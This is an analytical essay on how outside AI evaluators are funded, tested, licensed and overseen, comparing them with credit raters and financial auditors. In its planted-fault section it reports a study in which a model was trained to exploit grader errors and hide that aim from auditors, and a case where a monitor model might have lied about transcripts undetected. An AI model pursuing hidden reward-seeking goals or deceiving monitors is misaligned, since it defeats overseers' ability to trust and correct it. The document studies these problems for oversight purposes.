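Before relying on an outside evaluation, a reader would want to know whether the evaluator was free to report bad news, skilled enough to find it, and right about this particular result. An evaluator can do well on one of these and badly on another. METR takes no money from AI companies, but that doesn't prove its staff could find a well-hidden fault. Anthropic's testers are highly skilled, but they still published wrong scores from a faulty test. UK AISI is independent of developers and has repeatedly broken their safeguards, but it misjudged the design of its July tests, in which agents targeted real people.

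Each check on evaluators addresses a different problem. Banning developers from paying evaluators removes one reason to be lenient, but leaves evaluators with less money for staff and computing. An exam can show that evaluators are skilled, but a skilled evaluator can still soften a report to please a client. A second team may catch the first team's mistake, but it may not want to publish the correction if the developer decides whether to invite it back.

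### Money, free computing and the next invitation

The best-known evaluators have different policies on payment. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from frontier companies' employees or at their direction. Its funding comes mostly from donations by foundations and individuals. The British government funds UK AISI. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It discloses in every public report whether the company paid, and payment never depends on the result. Apollo Research has a different safeguard, an agreement that OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

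An evaluator that hopes to be hired again may be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the market for AI evaluation with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be generous, and securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings.

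METR's refusal of cash removes only part of this pressure, because it still needs access to models and "significant free tokens", which only the companies can give. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would set back much more than one report.

Evaluators and companies also recruit from the same small group of people. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, who heads METR, explains that it has to compete with frontier labs for staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, and found recurring names, shared funders and people who had come from industry. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. People with that background know where to look for problems,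 but an evaluator who hopes to work at a company soon has a reason to be lenient with it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing rules from nuclear inspection, bank supervision and financial auditing. Evaluators would wait for a set period before joining a company they had assessed or one of its competitors, and different people would carry out successive reviews. A waiting period makes recruitment harder, though, and a new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would leave too few experts, so they put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts.

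An evaluator's own policies can't stop a company from declining to invite it back. AISI doesn't depend on Anthropic for any of its funding, but Anthropic could still leave it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. Developers would have to pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access. This would require legislation, but it is the only proposal here that addresses both payment and selection.

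These pressures are well documented, but there is much less evidence of how often they change findings. METR has admitted feeling them, yet it still publicly contradicted Anthropic in November.

Early arrangements gave evaluators even less freedom. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR worked on them under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. OpenAI's control over what Transluce can publish is a milder version of the same problem.

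### The evaluators' own standard

On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that includes rules on evaluators' independence. Evaluators wrote these rules themselves. The lead author, Conrad Stosz, worked at Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio also helped develop the standard.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what AEF-1 requires. Evaluators must at least be able to send the model any query, and ideally should have access to its internal workings. They need enough computing power to repeat and vary their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the evaluation's scope and methods and how they present the results. Kalkar and colleagues add that people should not take part if they or their immediate family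 own shares in the evaluated company.

SecureBio has described how it follows the standard. It discloses which versions of a model it received and for how long, and says publicly if that access wasn't enough. The developer reads the report first and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but has no authority to hide a bad result. SecureBio then says whether the removals affect its conclusions.

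In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on evaluators who work inside companies. It asks for full editorial control, and for evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs and that have no other significant business with one. Under the last condition, the evaluation practice that Anthropic has built with the consultancy Accenture, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, would probably not count as independent when it assesses Anthropic. Transluce's own pilot is also hard to reconcile with the letter. Two months after the letter called for full editorial control, Transluce, the Forum's founder, accepted a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

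In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator has to disclose if a competitor owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

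The Forum could close the gap on jobs fairly easily, since other professions already have rules on this. Donors' investments are harder to cover, because an evaluator may not know what its donors own. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators, but that would be true of any voluntary standard.

Critics also attack evaluators for their beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman shares this concern and adds that the same groups are too close to industry. Closeness to industry would tend to make an evaluator miss dangers, while a strong prior belief in catastrophe might lead it to see dangers that aren't there.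 Rules about shares and salaries would not prevent the second error. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have views but ask that those views not settle the finding in advance. Somebody has to test evaluators on cases with a known answer to find out whether they meet this standard.

### Testing evaluators with planted faults

Forensic laboratories test their examiners on samples whose origin the organisers already know. Kalkar and colleagues propose testing AI evaluators the same way and, where possible, mixing the test cases into ordinary work so that the evaluators cannot tell which cases are tests. Examiners, like models, may take more care than usual when they know they are being tested.

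*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It learned the more general aim of doing whatever it believed the graders would reward, and it exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

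Four teams that knew nothing about the aim or the training then had three days to investigate the model. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Between them, they searched the data, drew revealing behaviour from the model and examined its internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts through an API and did not find the aim.

The result fits the view that deeper access matters, but one failure is weak evidence. If all four teams had been equally likely to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that the team with the least access was the one that failed. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the task is possible, which nobody had known. The search was easier in one respect than it might be in practice, because the planted aim came from documents in the training data, and an aim that arises by accident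 may not be traceable to particular documents.

A test like this could qualify evaluators because the examiners know which faults were planted, so they can count those an evaluator misses as well as those it finds. They would need many test models, because an evaluator that finds one planted fault may have been lucky. If it finds ten out of ten, the examiners can be 95% confident that it would find at least 74% of similar faults. For the examiners to be as confident that it would find at least 90%, it would have to find 29 out of 29. Some of the models should have no planted fault, or an evaluator could pass by reporting a fault every time.

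A pass would count only for the level of access the evaluator had during the exam. If a team found a hidden aim using the weights and training data, that would not show it could find one with ten days of API access, which is what METR had for Mythos 5.1.

The same method could test the tools that evaluators use. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts from the July attack and wasn't confident it would have noticed if Sol had lied. Someone outside the reading team could have added 50 transcripts, each altered to include a known deception. If Sol had reported 45 of them accurately, METR could have estimated that Sol missed about a tenth of similar deceptions.

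Planted faults work less well for dangers that nobody has imagined. An examiner in early 2026 might have planted a secret aim or a backdoor, but probably not a thousand agents that turn a package server into a message board. Examiners can add such a case once it has happened, so the exam would improve with each incident but always lag behind new dangers. They could partly compensate by having an inventive team build faults unlike any the evaluators have practised on. Even then, a high score would show only that the evaluators can find faults that someone else thought of.

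### How a wrong number survives

Competent and honest people still make mistakes, and these can go uncorrected for months. The results of Anthropic's model-training test depended on the type of processor, and when Anthropic reran the test in June 2026, several published scores changed by more than 40%. The published figure for Mythos Preview had been wrong since April, and older models' results had been wrong for longer.

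The correction didn't change a safety decision, because even the lower score put Mythos Preview above the threshold for top human performance. But the test was part of the evidence on whether a model could speed up AI research. If the threshold had been 50, correcting the published score from 42 to 61 would have moved the model from below it to above it.

Outsiders had little chance of catching this, because Anthropic ran the test on its own machines. An exact repeat might not have helped either, since a second team using the same mixture of processors could well have got a similar average and confirmed the wrong figure. A team that built its own version on fixed hardware would probably have got a different number, and somebody would have had to explain the difference.

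The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outside work that confirms a developer's claims from work that adds an independent method. Companies have reason to prefer confirmation, which is cheaper and requires them to disclose less. It can catch a copying error or a selective summary, but an independent method is more likely to reveal a flaw in the test itself.

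Reading the records of individual runs also helps, as it did when METR corrected its estimate for GPT-5.4. In its published principles, UK AISI asks evaluators to make such checks even when resources are short, and to report enough detail for others to replicate the analysis.

Two teams that test the same system can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The first team found half of the flaws that the second team found, so it may have found about half of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves about 6. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number of shared flaws.

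This estimate works only if the teams search independently. If they trained together and use the same tools, they tend to find the same flaws. With 7 shared flaws instead of 4, the estimate falls to about 11, the number they have already found, so the system looks almost fully explored. Close ties between evaluators therefore matter even if all of them are honest. METR and AISI, for instance, are partners, and AISI helps fund METR.

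The testers of Fable 5 reached different verdicts in June, but they attacked different versions and counted success differently, so nobody could do this calculation from their published results. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. To make the estimate possible, those organisations would also have to compare their lists of flaws, at least in private.

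Publishing a test's methods in full lets anyone look for mistakes, but developers could then train on the tasks. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares a model's results on them with its results on tasks SecureBio has shared. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores and publishes corrections when it finds errors in its reports. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders can't check the private tasks for mistakes. Another evaluator would have to inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

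### Assurance levels, licences and yearly audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much the auditors had to take the company's word. At AAL-1, which they consider the best current practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information and look at the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, but at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

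Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. The embedded assessments of autumn 2026 moved towards AAL-2 because evaluators saw private data, but each covered only a few subjects. Stating the level of an assessment would stop a company from presenting a week of prompting as a full audit. The level would not indicate the auditors' skill, so Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme. They propose that a conclusion expire automatically when an assumption behind it no longer holds, for example because the model has changed.

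Several American states are deciding who may call themselves an evaluator. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws and bills as they stood in October 2026, and the table compares four of them with Brundage and colleagues' proposal.

| Plan | Status | Who has to be evaluated | Who approves evaluators |
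|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal, January 2026 | Nobody yet | An accreditation programme, with a non-profit body to oversee auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody; pilot with up to five IVOs | The state's consumer protection department |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | Not specified |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency |
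| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | The US Department of Commerce |

Illinois requires an audit but doesn't name anyone to approve the auditors. California will approve evaluators, but companies don't have to use them. Verification is voluntary in Connecticut, and a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. That may attract companies, but it also gives them a reason to look for a lenient IVO.

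The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. Auditors will have to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the developer "retains" the auditor, which suggests it will choose and pay the firm. An auditor could also correctly confirm that a company had published its safety framework and run every test it promised, and still not notice that one of them depended on the processor.

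Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes federal legislation that would give evaluators' findings much greater consequences. Frontier labs would have to carry out risk assessments, allow outside testing and host evaluators, and the government could block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If evaluators had access throughout, even 60 days would give them more than 40 weekdays, about twice the minimum access period in the EU's Code of Practice.

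Kalkar and colleagues criticise an earlier draft bill that Anthropic floated in Congress. Under that draft, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that this threshold makes evaluators answer the questions developers consider important and leaves out more common harms. It would also be very hard to show that a risk is imminent, particularly for evaluators who rely on the company for evidence.

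Once a finding can stop a company from training a model, false alarms become harmful too. Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous, and that evaluators catch 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Planted-fault tests that include sound models could measure them, and it would make sense to do this before giving evaluators' findings the force of law.

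### Where the checking stops

If evaluators need an inspector, the inspector seems to need one too, and so on without end. The same problem arises in financial auditing. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects the firms that audit public companies. Companies must pay fees to fund it, so an audit firm can't cut off its money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees the PCAOB and approves its budget.

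The chain can end there because each layer does a smaller job than the one below. The PCAOB reviews parts of selected audits to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion, but doesn't audit every company again. The SEC supervises the PCAOB without repeating its reviews, and answers to Congress. Each layer can be fallible as long as it makes careless or dishonest work below it likely enough to be discovered.

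The arrangement can still fail. In 2019 the SEC fined the audit firm KPMG $50 million, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. One source was a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired. AI evaluators who took blind tests would be similarly tempted to get details in advance, and people move between organisations in this field at least as freely. So rules about changing jobs would also protect the tests of competence.

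Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body might work. It would review a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that had drawn credible complaints. An evaluator that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new work.

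Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the comparison with accounting has limits. A financial auditor checks a fixed set of books against shared rules, while an AI model changes often and there is no agreed definition of "safe enough". An AI inspectorate could already check whether evaluators had disclosed their conflicts of interest, kept proper records and drawn only conclusions their evidence supports. It would have more trouble judging whether a test measures the danger it is meant to, because experts still disagree about that. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore phase in stricter requirements as researchers validate the methods.

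Government testers also need checking. The American plans in the table concentrate on private evaluators, but an older European proposal, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), would have an expert group examine the methods and results of the EU's AI Office as well as those of companies and private evaluators. AISI investigated its July failure itself and published an account, but an outsider might have asked harder questions about why nobody had watched the runs.

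### Who could get a licence

Accreditation could also make the present small group of evaluators permanent. To prove its competence, an organisation needs secure premises, a lot of computing power and experience with frontier models. Developers have mostly given the access needed for that experience to a few groups in the United States and Britain. If licensing bodies require such experience, newcomers can't get a licence without access, and developers will have little reason to give access to anyone without a licence.

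Adan and colleagues studied who controls the resources for evaluation in 12 African projects and in three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. Most of the network's ten members are from rich countries, and Kenya is the only African member. The institutes that led each joint test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model themselves. Across the cases, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing and model access had partial independence at most.

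The sample is small and consists of projects that left good records, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it points to a weakness in AEF-1, which assumes evaluators can already get adequate access. The problem also affects what evaluators find. A model's safeguards may work less well in Kiswahili than in English, and a licensed firm in San Francisco is less likely to notice.

Kalkar and colleagues propose several ways to keep the field open. A licence would cover a defined type of work, so a group that specialises in fraud wouldn't need to show that it could test for biological weapons. Small organisations could meet simpler administrative requirements or join a consortium, and the common fund would set aside grants for newcomers. These measures would let more groups qualify, but a consortium still needs a lead organisation that is accountable for the work. If the lead is always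 the member with the computers and access to the model, the Kenyan researchers would still have to ask someone else to run their test, even with a licence.
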